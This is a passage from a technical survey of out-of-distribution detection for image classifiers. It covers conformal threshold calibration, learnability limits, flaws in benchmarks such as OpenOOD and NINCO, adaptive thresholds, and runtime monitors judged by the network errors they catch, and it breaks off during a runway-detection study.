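The control system in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) had a target rate of 4% and an actual rate of 4.4% with its particular calibration set.

Engineers who need more assurance can follow *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025), which uses the Beta distribution to find a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below a limit with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of staying below 5% with 999 images, the engineer would use the 41st smallest score instead of the 50th. The average false alarm rate then drops to 4.1%, but the detector misses somewhat more out-of-distribution images. Bates and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for all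 thresholds at once, so an engineer can look at the scores before choosing a threshold.

### Exchangeability and video

Images are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent images drawn from one fixed source meet this condition. Consecutive video frames usually violate it through both dependence and distribution shift, two problems that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes. The frames are dependent because each closely resembles the one before it, so their order matters. Their distribution shifts as a car drives from a city into a forest or as afternoon turns to dusk.

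Ten drives of ten minutes each, at 30 frames a second, provide 180,000 calibration frames, but the effective sample size is closer to ten because frames from the same drive are similar. If all ten drives took place in dry weather, the calibration set provides almost no information about rain.

One solution is to treat each whole drive as a single item. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) extends the definition of exchangeability in this way, using the records of different hospital patients as an example. With ten drives, the engineer could set the threshold at the lowest score across all of them. If an eleventh drive is exchangeable with them, it has a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of triggering any false alarm. Reducing this to 1% would take 99 drives. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) similarly calibrates a failure detector on whole episodes of normal robot operation, with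 a threshold that varies over the episode. The paper treats its error rate as approximate because it leaves out the correction for small samples.

Dependence between frames may, on its own, weaken the conformal guarantee less than the theory suggests. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated series in which each random error overlapped with the previous t errors. The guarantee weakened roughly in proportion to t/n, and they proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of series. At 30 frames per second, half an hour of calibration video gives n = 54,000. If frames influence each other for one second, t is 30 and the ratio is less than 0.1%. If the influence lasts five minutes, the ratio is 17%. These results apply only when the statistics of the series stay the same over time, so they don't cover the drive into dusk.

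### What ID data cannot bound

The conformal guarantee covers only new ID inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states its version of the guarantee for a fresh sample of clean data and adds that how well the method flags outliers depends on the quality of the score.

A one-dimensional example shows why ID data alone cannot determine how many OOD inputs a detector misses. Let the ID data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the score be −|x|. A threshold of −1.96 flags 5% of ID inputs. If the OOD inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, the detector misses 2% of them. It misses 83% if their mean is 1 instead, and practically all of them if they all lie very close to 0. The ID data, the threshold and the false alarm rate are identical in all three cases, so collecting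 more ID samples could not show which case applies.

The spread is similar on real benchmarks. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) cites miss rates from 32% to 91% on OpenOOD, a standard set of OOD tests, for detectors that accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm that trains only on ID data can succeed. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in some allowed collection, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible for its type of model as the training set grows.

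Detection is not learnable if the collection includes every possible pair, because in some pairs the same input could come from either source. Suppose an image is twice as common among ID inputs as among OOD inputs. If one input in ten is OOD, the odds that the image is ID are 0.9 × 2 to 0.1, or 18 to 1, so accepting it is better. If nine inputs in ten are OOD, the odds are 0.1 × 2 to 0.9, or 2 to 9, so flagging it is better. An algorithm cannot estimate the proportion of OOD inputs from ID training data alone, so it cannot determine which choice is right.

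OOD detection can be unlearnable even when the in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap. A finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples where OOD inputs may lie. For detectors based on ordinary fully connected networks, including those with softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28 images with 256 grey levels, and the theorem does not guarantee that a detector can learn from a realistic amount of data.

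*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives more optimistic results. It allows the amount of data needed to depend on the pair of distributions, instead of requiring one amount that works for all pairs. Even then, a lack of overlap between the distributions is not enough by itself to make OOD detection learnable, but several further assumptions are. The table combines the two sets of results.

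| Assumption | Learnable? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Fang and colleagues |
| No overlap | No, in general | Both |
| Only finitely many possible ID distributions | Only if, for each one, a single detector is close to the best possible on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it | Fang and colleagues |
| A minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs | Yes, with a suitable model | Both |
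| No overlap, and the density of the ID or OOD data cannot change abruptly | Yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions, unless the ID data also have a density | Garov and Chaudhuri |

The minimum distance explains much of how detectors perform in practice. House numbers look quite different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so detecting them is learnable in principle. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with the ID data, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is feasible.

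Changing the threshold does not avoid these limits. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere. Every positive result depends on an assumption about the OOD inputs, such as their distance from the ID data, and an engineer can't verify that assumption from ID images alone.

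### How many OOD images a test needs

With a sample of OOD images, the engineer can bound the miss rate for that kind of image. Suppose the detector misses a proportion p of them. The probability that it catches all m images in an independent test is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For m = 300, this gives 0.99%. If the true miss rate were higher, the chance of a test with no misses would be less than 5%. The limit is approximately 3/m, so supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about ten times as many images (2,995), again with no misses. One miss raises the requirement to 473 images for a limit of 1% and about 4,740 for 0.1%.

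These limits apply only to the mixture that the engineer sampled. If the 300 images consist of 100 each of fog, snow and glare, the result supports a miss rate below 1% for that mixture but only below about 3% for snow alone, and it gives no limit for dust, which was not sampled. The limits also require independent images, so 300 frames from one foggy drive would not support them.

Finding the right population to sample is therefore the hard part. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) suggest using everything a fleet of cars records over a long period, such as a year, including situations outside the operational design domain. A manufacturer could first sell the cameras as part of a driver assistance feature, which people use in all reasonable conditions, and later upgrade the cars to automated driving in a narrower domain. This would yield realistic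 OOD images, though rare kinds could still be absent. A kind that makes up 1% of the OOD images has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 299.

### Rare OOD inputs and false alarms

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If practically all of them are normal, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate flags about 5,400 normal frames every hour.

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is OOD and the detector catches 95% of those. In an average hour:

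| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| ID | 107,989.2 | 5,399.5 |
| Total | 108,000 | 5,409.7 |

Only 0.2% of the flags are real (10.3 of about 5,410). A driver who receives these warnings would soon ignore them. For half the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one normal frame in 10,500. Calibrating for this would take at least 10,500 exchangeable ID images, and such a low threshold would almost certainly miss more OOD frames.

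When inputs arrive in batches, the detector can limit the share of flags that are false instead of the false alarm rate. Bates and colleagues give each input a conformal p-value, calculated by adding one to the number of calibration scores at or below its own score and dividing the sum by n + 1. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of all m inputs, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most jα/m, and flags the j inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, if the data are independent, the expected share of flags that are false is at most α, on average over calibration sets.

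The procedure requires stronger evidence when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 X-rays overnight with α = 0.1 and 999 calibration images, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If only one X-ray has this p-value and the others look ordinary, the procedure flags nothing, because a single flag requires a p-value of at most 0.0001. If ten X-rays have it, the threshold rises to 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, and the procedure flags all ten. With a large enough calibration set, the procedure could flag a single unusual X-ray.

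Some ways of combining p-values are unsafe because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard method for deciding whether a batch contains any outliers, can raise false alarms on 20.5% of clean batches instead of the intended 5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set.

### Thresholds that change in operation

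A fixed threshold can become out of date as cameras age or the seasons change. The usual conformal solution is adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the percentile according to the errors observed so far, as *Conformal time series decomposition with component-wise exchangeability* (2024) describes. Using it for OOD detection requires someone to find out which flags were wrong.

ASAT, the system that Yamada and colleagues propose, gets this information from people, who label every flagged input and a random 20% of accepted inputs. The system counts each OOD image in the random sample five times to account for the unchecked 80%. It estimates the miss rate from these counts, adds a margin for uncertainty, and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the total below 5%. It also occasionally retrains the score on the OOD images it has found.

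At first the system has no OOD images, so it flags everything. In tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data, it later kept the miss rate below 5% while the kind of OOD data stayed the same. When the researchers switched from easy to difficult OOD images, the miss rate exceeded 5% until the system had collected enough new examples. The formal guarantee assumes that the OOD distribution doesn't change and that the labels are correct, and it applies to a more cautious version of the system than the one tested. The system also needs a lot of labelling, which might be manageable for a hospital that handles a few hundred scans a day, but a camera at 30 frames a second would need more than 21,600 labels an hour.

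Other methods look for changes in the data stream. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (2025) runs several copies of a detector that restart their learning at different times, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of change. The method's limit on false alarms applies within each period of stable data. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that a changing threshold can outperform any fixed one. The proof covers detectors that decide when a whole stream has changed and the model needs updating, so it does not directly apply to a detector that judges single images.

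Detectors that update themselves without labels can reinforce their own mistakes. Balachandran studied a type that stores inputs it considers OOD and compares new inputs with them. If it stores an ID image by mistake, similar ID images look more like OOD inputs, and it stores those too. If a proportion ρ of the stored images are mistakes, and the next stored image is a mistake with probability a + bρ, the proportion settles at a/(1 − b) when that value is below 1. With a = 0.04, it settles at 8% for b = 0.5 but at 80% for b = 0.95. Balachandran measured values of b of about 0.95. When OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the images stored as OOD were actually ID, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

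Judging new additions against a fixed set of ID images stopped this feedback, but the additions did not improve detection. Balachandran therefore also proposes a method that adjusts the threshold but not the score. It estimates an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs in the unlabelled stream. If that limit is 5%, flagging 9.5% of all inputs flags at most 10% of the ID inputs, even if every flagged input is ID. With an added safety margin, the method kept the average false alarm rate at 4.2%, against a limit of 10%. In the median case, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as an ideal threshold would have.

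Some of this loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose 5% of inputs are OOD and look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ID inputs. Those ID inputs make up 9.5% of the stream, so 14.5% of the stream looks equally suspicious. The same stream could also arise if every input were ID and the ID data had changed. A detector that must keep false alarms below 10% in that case can flag only 10% of the stream, so it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the OOD inputs. A camera lens that slowly gets dirty creates the same ambiguity. If the threshold adapts to the blurred images, the detector will accept them as normal, and somebody has to inspect the lens or check the network's answers to find out whether it should.

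## How detectors are tested and where the tests mislead

Researchers usually test detectors on ready-made image collections. They train a classifier on one collection, such as CIFAR-10, and treat its held-out images as ID. They take the OOD images from other collections, whose classes should not overlap with those of the first. They score every image and report AUROC and FPR95. Most results in the previous sections come from tests like this. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but the results depend heavily on which collections the researchers choose.

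### OpenOOD

For years, research groups tested detectors on different image collections. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. OpenOOD is their attempt at a common test. It fixes the ID and OOD images and sets aside separate OOD images for choosing a method's constants. It also leaves out some older test images, including resized LSUN scenes, because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect.

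OpenOOD divides its OOD collections into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both collections of small photographs of objects. The far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD collections are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD collections are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

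The table gives AUROCs from the 2023 paper. ReAct and ASH both adjust the activations just before the logits and then compute an energy-style score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
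| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | – | – |

On ImageNet, ASH improves AUROC over the softmax baseline by 0.105 for far-OOD images but by only 0.022 for near-OOD images. OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 is not the miss rate defined earlier. AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive.

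Researchers still use OpenOOD, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes some of its comparison figures from the OpenOOD leaderboard. Near-OOD images also remain harder to detect than far-OOD images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a CLIP-based detector with an AUROC of 0.967 on Textures, a far-OOD dataset, but 0.842 on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset.

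### OOD test sets that contain ID objects

An OOD test set for ImageNet should contain no objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found that many of these images contained such objects.

The table shows the share of ID images they found. The last two columns are calculated for a perfect detector, assuming these images score like any other ID images. If their share is c, the perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 − c/2 and an apparent FPR95 of 0.95c.

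| Test set | Share of ID images | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |

Sometimes the classes overlap, as with hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. In other cases, the picture also contains an ID object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

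These errors can make a better network look worse. In one image of an empty desert road, a vision transformer (a newer type of network) confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a miss. ResNet-50, an older network, did not recognise the pole, gave the image a low score, and was credited with detecting the image as out-of-distribution. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses contained in-distribution objects.

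Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. But OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet averages the scores on NINCO and SSB-hard, so even a perfect detector might score only about 0.90.

Conversely, test results can be inflated if a network saw the "unfamiliar" objects during earlier training on a larger collection. *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns of this and offers 3.1 million images from a specialised industrial setting as an alternative. The evidence for this effect is mixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for it on NINCO and found that classes that had appeared in the earlier training did not benefit noticeably more than others.

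### Objects that a detector never scores

Tests for object detection networks have further faults. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found ID objects in the OOD images of the standard benchmark. For example, some images showed dining tables, but their labels listed only cutlery, glasses and food.

The benchmark also scores only the boxes that the network draws. If the network draws no box around an unfamiliar object, the test records no mistake. Suppose 100 unfamiliar objects appear, the network draws boxes around 40 of them, and the OOD detector flags 38 of the boxes. The miss rate is 5% of the boxes, but the system has failed to flag 62 of the 100 objects, all of which matter to a car's safety. *FindMeIfYouCan* recommends measures from open-set object detection that also count objects without boxes and check whether the boxes are in the right places.

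### Rankings that change with the test

In the OpenOOD table, ASH is the best method on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score does well on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain softmax on ImageNet's near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark.

The ranking also depends on the network. ASH and ReAct were the two best scores on ResNet-50, but both did much worse on transformers. Results may differ even between networks with the same architecture if they were trained differently. Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), reports that OOD detectors performed differently depending on the stage of training at which he applied them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines the effect of training on a larger scale, testing 21 detection methods on 56 differently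 trained versions of ResNet-50.

An engineer can't choose a detector by its leaderboard rank alone, because that rank may not carry over to their own system. If the network changes, even through further training on the same images, the detector needs a new test.

### Tuning on the same kind of OOD image

Developers fit the constants or weights of many methods with OOD images and normally test the result on held-out images. But if both sets come from the same OOD collection, the method may have learned to recognise that collection and little else.

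Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this inflates the results. For each OOD collection, they fitted a score twice, once using half the images from that collection and once using only images from other OOD collections. They tested both versions on the other half of the collection, so any difference came from fitting the score on images from that collection.

The table gives average AUROCs. Lee and Kang designed the score in the first row to need no OOD images. It compares an image's distance to the nearest class with the variance of its distances to all the classes.

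| What they fitted | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Linear score on 13 summary numbers | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear score on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted score did worse on new collections than an unfitted score, even though the last row would look like a great success in an ordinary test.

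Lee and Kang fitted linear scores to an image's distances from all the classes, first in class order and then sorted by size. Both versions use the same distances, but sorting hides which class each one belongs to. The unsorted version had the larger inflation on every network, so the number of weights was not the only cause. The unsorted version could learn, for example, that images close to one particular class usually come from the texture collection, which would help on more textures but not on other unfamiliar images.

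Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's separate validation images did not inflate results on average, so this practice seems safe. ODIN's original procedure chose new constants for each OOD collection, which is closer to the second row of the table.

Training outliers can also make a test misleading. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD had classes in common between its training outliers and its test images, which turned the test into ordinary classification. OpenGAN may also have benefited from favourable tests. In the newer version of OpenOOD, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.537 for near-OOD images and 0.546 for far-OOD images, far below the 0.973 that Kong and Ramanan reported for CIFAR. The tests used different images, so the way developers tuned OpenGAN may explain only part of the gap.

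### Errors in the labels

ID test images can also show objects outside the ID classes. Annotators in an earlier project re-examined all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the usual source of ID test images, and could not confidently assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, studied these 2,597 more closely and found that 655 showed an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

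These errors make a good detector appear to raise more false alarms than it does. Suppose a detector gives the 655 images the lowest scores. A threshold that seems to accept 95% of ID images flags 2,500 images, but 655 of those flags are correct. The actual false alarm rate is 1,845 out of 49,345, or 3.7%, instead of the apparent 5%.

Errors in the training labels could do more harm, because they affect the network and the detector themselves. People checked ImageNet's training images in much the same way, so similar mistakes are likely. If 1.3% of the 1.2 million training images also show objects outside the listed classes, that is about 16,000 images. Training would raise the network's confidence in the wrong class for each one, and a nearest-neighbour score would store them all as examples of ID data. Isolated mistakes may have little effect, but consistently mislabelling one kind of fish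 as another would be worse, because the detector would then have many examples that make the wrong fish look like ID data.

### Why near-OOD inputs are harder

In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differed from the ID images only in content. Far-OOD images also looked obviously different, which gave detectors a second kind of evidence. For ImageNet, the newer version sorts image collections into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well existing detectors perform on them, so its near-OOD images are harder partly by definition.

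The 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set make an especially difficult near-OOD test. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested many combinations of network and detector on them, and every combination missed at least 51% of the images. For the best supervised methods, the miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so small differences in photographic style may help a detector. Detectors don't get that help when all the images come from the same source. But the 655 images had also misled the people who originally checked ImageNet, so they are harder to detect than images of typical unseen objects.

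Bitterwolf and colleagues examined each class in the NINCO dataset separately. Their best detector combined a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, yet it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions. It also missed 84% of doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels.

The fur seal pictures contained enough information to identify the animals. A similar network trained on about 21,000 classes, including "fur seal", classified 92% of the pictures correctly. The first network's training also began with this larger set of classes, but it ended with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include sea lions but not fur seals. This last stage did not require the network to tell the two animals apart, so it may have weakened the features that distinguish them.

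### Background and style

A detector can also do well on a test by reacting to differences unrelated to content. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues added altered ImageNet images to the ID test set, including blurred photographs, drawings and a newly collected sample, all showing objects from the same 1,000 classes. The AUROC of most methods on near-OOD images fell by more than 10 percentage points. For softmax, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608, because many altered ID images scored as low as images of unknown objects.

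Whether the extra flags are a fault depends on the application. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 54%, so some of the flags would have been useful warnings. A test that scored detectors on how well they catch the classifier's errors could credit those warnings.

Training on altered images improved detection. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 0.782 to 0.822 in the ordinary test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training makes the network rely less on incidental details, such as fine patterns that happen to accompany a class.

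### Many kinds of shift

A camera failure can produce an image with no content. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested for this with 17 sets of simple artificial images, called unit tests, that any good detector should reject. They suggest that a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images in a set.

Many detectors failed unit tests. The Mahalanobis score was among the better scores on natural photographs, but it failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of the 26 networks in the study. On one ConvNeXt network, it accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while on the vision transformer it rejected them all.

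Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues built the BROAD benchmark around ImageNet in *Expecting The Unexpected*. Its 12 datasets cover five kinds of shift: images of new classes, adversarial changes, computer-generated images, strong corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs with objects from two known classes. The last kind matters because a security system given an image of a knife and a hat could report only the hat.

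The table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer:

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
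| Combination of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The Mahalanobis score over all layers is the best single score in the table for corrupted images. But on images with two classes its AUROC is 0.26, far below chance, meaning it usually rates these ambiguous images as more familiar than ordinary ones.

To combine eight existing scores, Guille-Escuret and colleagues computed them for correctly classified ID images kept out of training, then fitted a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to the results. A new image gets a low score if its combination of eight values is unusual, even if each value is common on its own. The histogram score would miss such a combination because it treats its components separately. The method needs no OOD images, although its designers chose which scores to combine.

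Combining scores helped less on ResNet-50, where a similar combination averaged 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the best single score. Computing so many scores takes up to about 14 times as long as running the network. A faster version with five scores adds 19% to 25% to the network's running time and still averages 0.83 on the transformer.

### Adversarial inputs as the worst case

Unlike the previous tests, an adversarial test uses images designed to fool the detector. It looks for the worst result within a stated limit, called the threat model, which usually lets the attacker change each pixel by up to a small amount. The attacker either starts with an OOD image and tries to make the detector accept it, or starts with an ID image and tries to make the network misclassify it without the detector flagging it.

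BROAD tests adversarial changes to ID images of at most 0.05 per pixel. When the attacker had full access to the vision transformer, one standard attack reduced its accuracy from 85.3% to 0.4%. Images altered to fool a different network left its accuracy at 66% to 77%. The adversarial column in the table averages the results from both kinds of attack.

Those AUROCs are probably too optimistic, because the attacks targeted only the classifier. Guille-Escuret and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner, who defeated ten detection methods by designing attacks that took the detector into account. The earlier results for Outlier Exposure showed that attacks on OOD images can be just as effective.

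A defence that has survived only its designers' own attacks provides weak evidence of robustness. ProoD's certificate is stronger evidence because it covers every change to the image within a set size limit, although the guaranteed performance is poor. A detector without such a proof may still be useful, since an attacker has to defeat it as well as the classifier.

The OpenOOD test sets that *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists contain no adversarial images, so standard rankings don't measure how well detectors handle them.

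### A test for a particular system

A safety engineer needs a test based on what the system will encounter. For the front camera of a car, it could contain these groups:

| Group | Images to include | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | Black, white and grey frames; blur; a scratched lens; a loose mounting | Miss rate for each fault |
| Weather and light | Fog, snow, glare and darkness at several strengths | False alarm rate inside the operational design domain and miss rate outside it |
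| Unseen objects | Objects missing from the training data, some of them similar to known classes, both alone and beside familiar objects | Miss rate for each kind, with ignored objects counted as misses |
| Ordinary ID variation | New roads, seasons, vehicles and cameras of the same model | False alarm rate for each condition |

Results for each group of test images should be reported separately because an average can hide a serious failure. A detector that rejects every sensor fault but misses 60% of unseen objects has an average miss rate of 30% across the two groups, which doesn't describe its performance on either. Each group also needs enough independent images to support a limit on its miss rate. If deliberate attacks are plausible, the test should include a group for them, with a stated threat model.

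Before the test, people should check the OOD images for stray ID objects, and the engineer should freeze the network, score and threshold. Hodge and colleagues recommend that independent testers verify the model before deployment, and the same separation would help when testing the detector. The testers could withhold one whole kind of OOD image, such as snow, from the developers until the end. The result on snow would give some idea of how the detector handles a kind of input that its developers did not prepare for.

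## Whether flagged inputs are the ones the model gets wrong

Most of the tests described so far measure how well a detector flags OOD images and accepts ID ones. A safety engineer also needs to know whether the flagged images are the ones the network gets wrong, because a detector can separate ID from OOD images perfectly and still miss most of the network's errors.

### Four kinds of input

Every input is either ID or OOD, and the network's output for it is either correct or wrong. The table gives invented counts for 1,100 images:

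| | Network correct | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 960 | 40 |
| OOD | 70 | 30 |

A perfect OOD detector accepts the whole top row and flags the whole bottom row. It catches 30 of the 70 errors, misses the other 40, and rejects 70 correct outputs. A better score or threshold can't improve these results, because the detector already separates in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs perfectly.

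The detector still lowers the error rate from 6.4% (70 of 1,100 outputs) to 4% (40 of the 1,000 accepted outputs), which is the rate that engineers would have measured on ID test data. A perfect OOD detector therefore keeps the error rate at its measured level but can't reduce it further.

Rejecting the 70 correct outputs also has some benefit, because before the system went into service, nobody had evidence that the network would handle those images. If the OOD images all show unseen classes, this cell of the table is empty, because the network can't classify any of them correctly.

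### Scoring detectors by the errors they catch

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge runtime monitors by the network errors they catch. It calls this task out-of-model-scope detection, where the model scope is the set of inputs the network handles correctly. The paper treats OOD detection as a proxy for this task and sets out to measure how good a proxy it is.

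They also consider errors a clearer target. In one of their examples, brightening CIFAR-10 images reduced a network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly. Researchers could reasonably call those images ID or OOD, but there is much less doubt about which ones the network misclassified.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the ID data. They paired each with nine OOD collections:

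- three collections of images from unseen classes
- three altered copies of the ID test images, with changed brightness, blur or coarse pixels
- three sets of adversarial images, each from a different standard attack

With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. In each one, the researchers used the true ID and OOD labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught. On unseen classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

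The 93% depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on 10,000 ID images, and the test adds 10,000 images of unseen classes. The network gets 500 ID images and all 10,000 unseen-class images wrong, so a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors. If the test adds only 100 images of unseen classes, the same detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. OOD inputs are usually rare in service, so the problem may be far larger than the published median suggests.

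Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, using a statistical test on each pair across the 54 scenarios. Four were the softmax and energy scores, each with and without ReAct. The others were the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest box around the training features and flags any input outside it. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were meant to catch the model's errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead on OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the target was errors.

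The ranking could change again with realistic thresholds. Outside-the-Box needs no threshold, but the other five monitors used the one that best balanced catching their targets against avoiding false alarms. Nobody can find that threshold in service without knowing the right answers.

The error-based view also changes how engineers should fit a monitor. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. For a monitor meant to catch errors, those images are bad examples of normal data, and their unusual features can stretch the boxes a long way. Removing such images raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its flags that were real errors stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also counts a monitor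 as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether the inputs are ID or OOD.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

The runway study that Dario and colleagues published in April 2026 tests whether several monitors can together cover the gaps that each one leaves. It divides inputs that may cause errors into three groups and assigns a monitor to each:

- **Inputs outside the ODD.** This monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the specified limits. It can't check the weather or the light, because the dataset does not record them.
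- **Inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data.** This monitor measures four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It flags the image if any of them is more extreme than nearly all the training images.
- **Errors on ID inputs.** This monitor of model scope resembles Outside-the-Box. It groups the network's logits for correct detections in the training images, draws a box around each group, and flags a detection that falls outside all the boxes.

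The monitors run in that order, with the network between the last two. The network is a small version of YOLOv5, an object detector from the same family as the YOLO v4 vehicle detector described earlier. Dario and colleagues trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 more runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, or if the overlap between its box and the runway's true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together.

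They report three measures, each as a share of all test images. The safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. The availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

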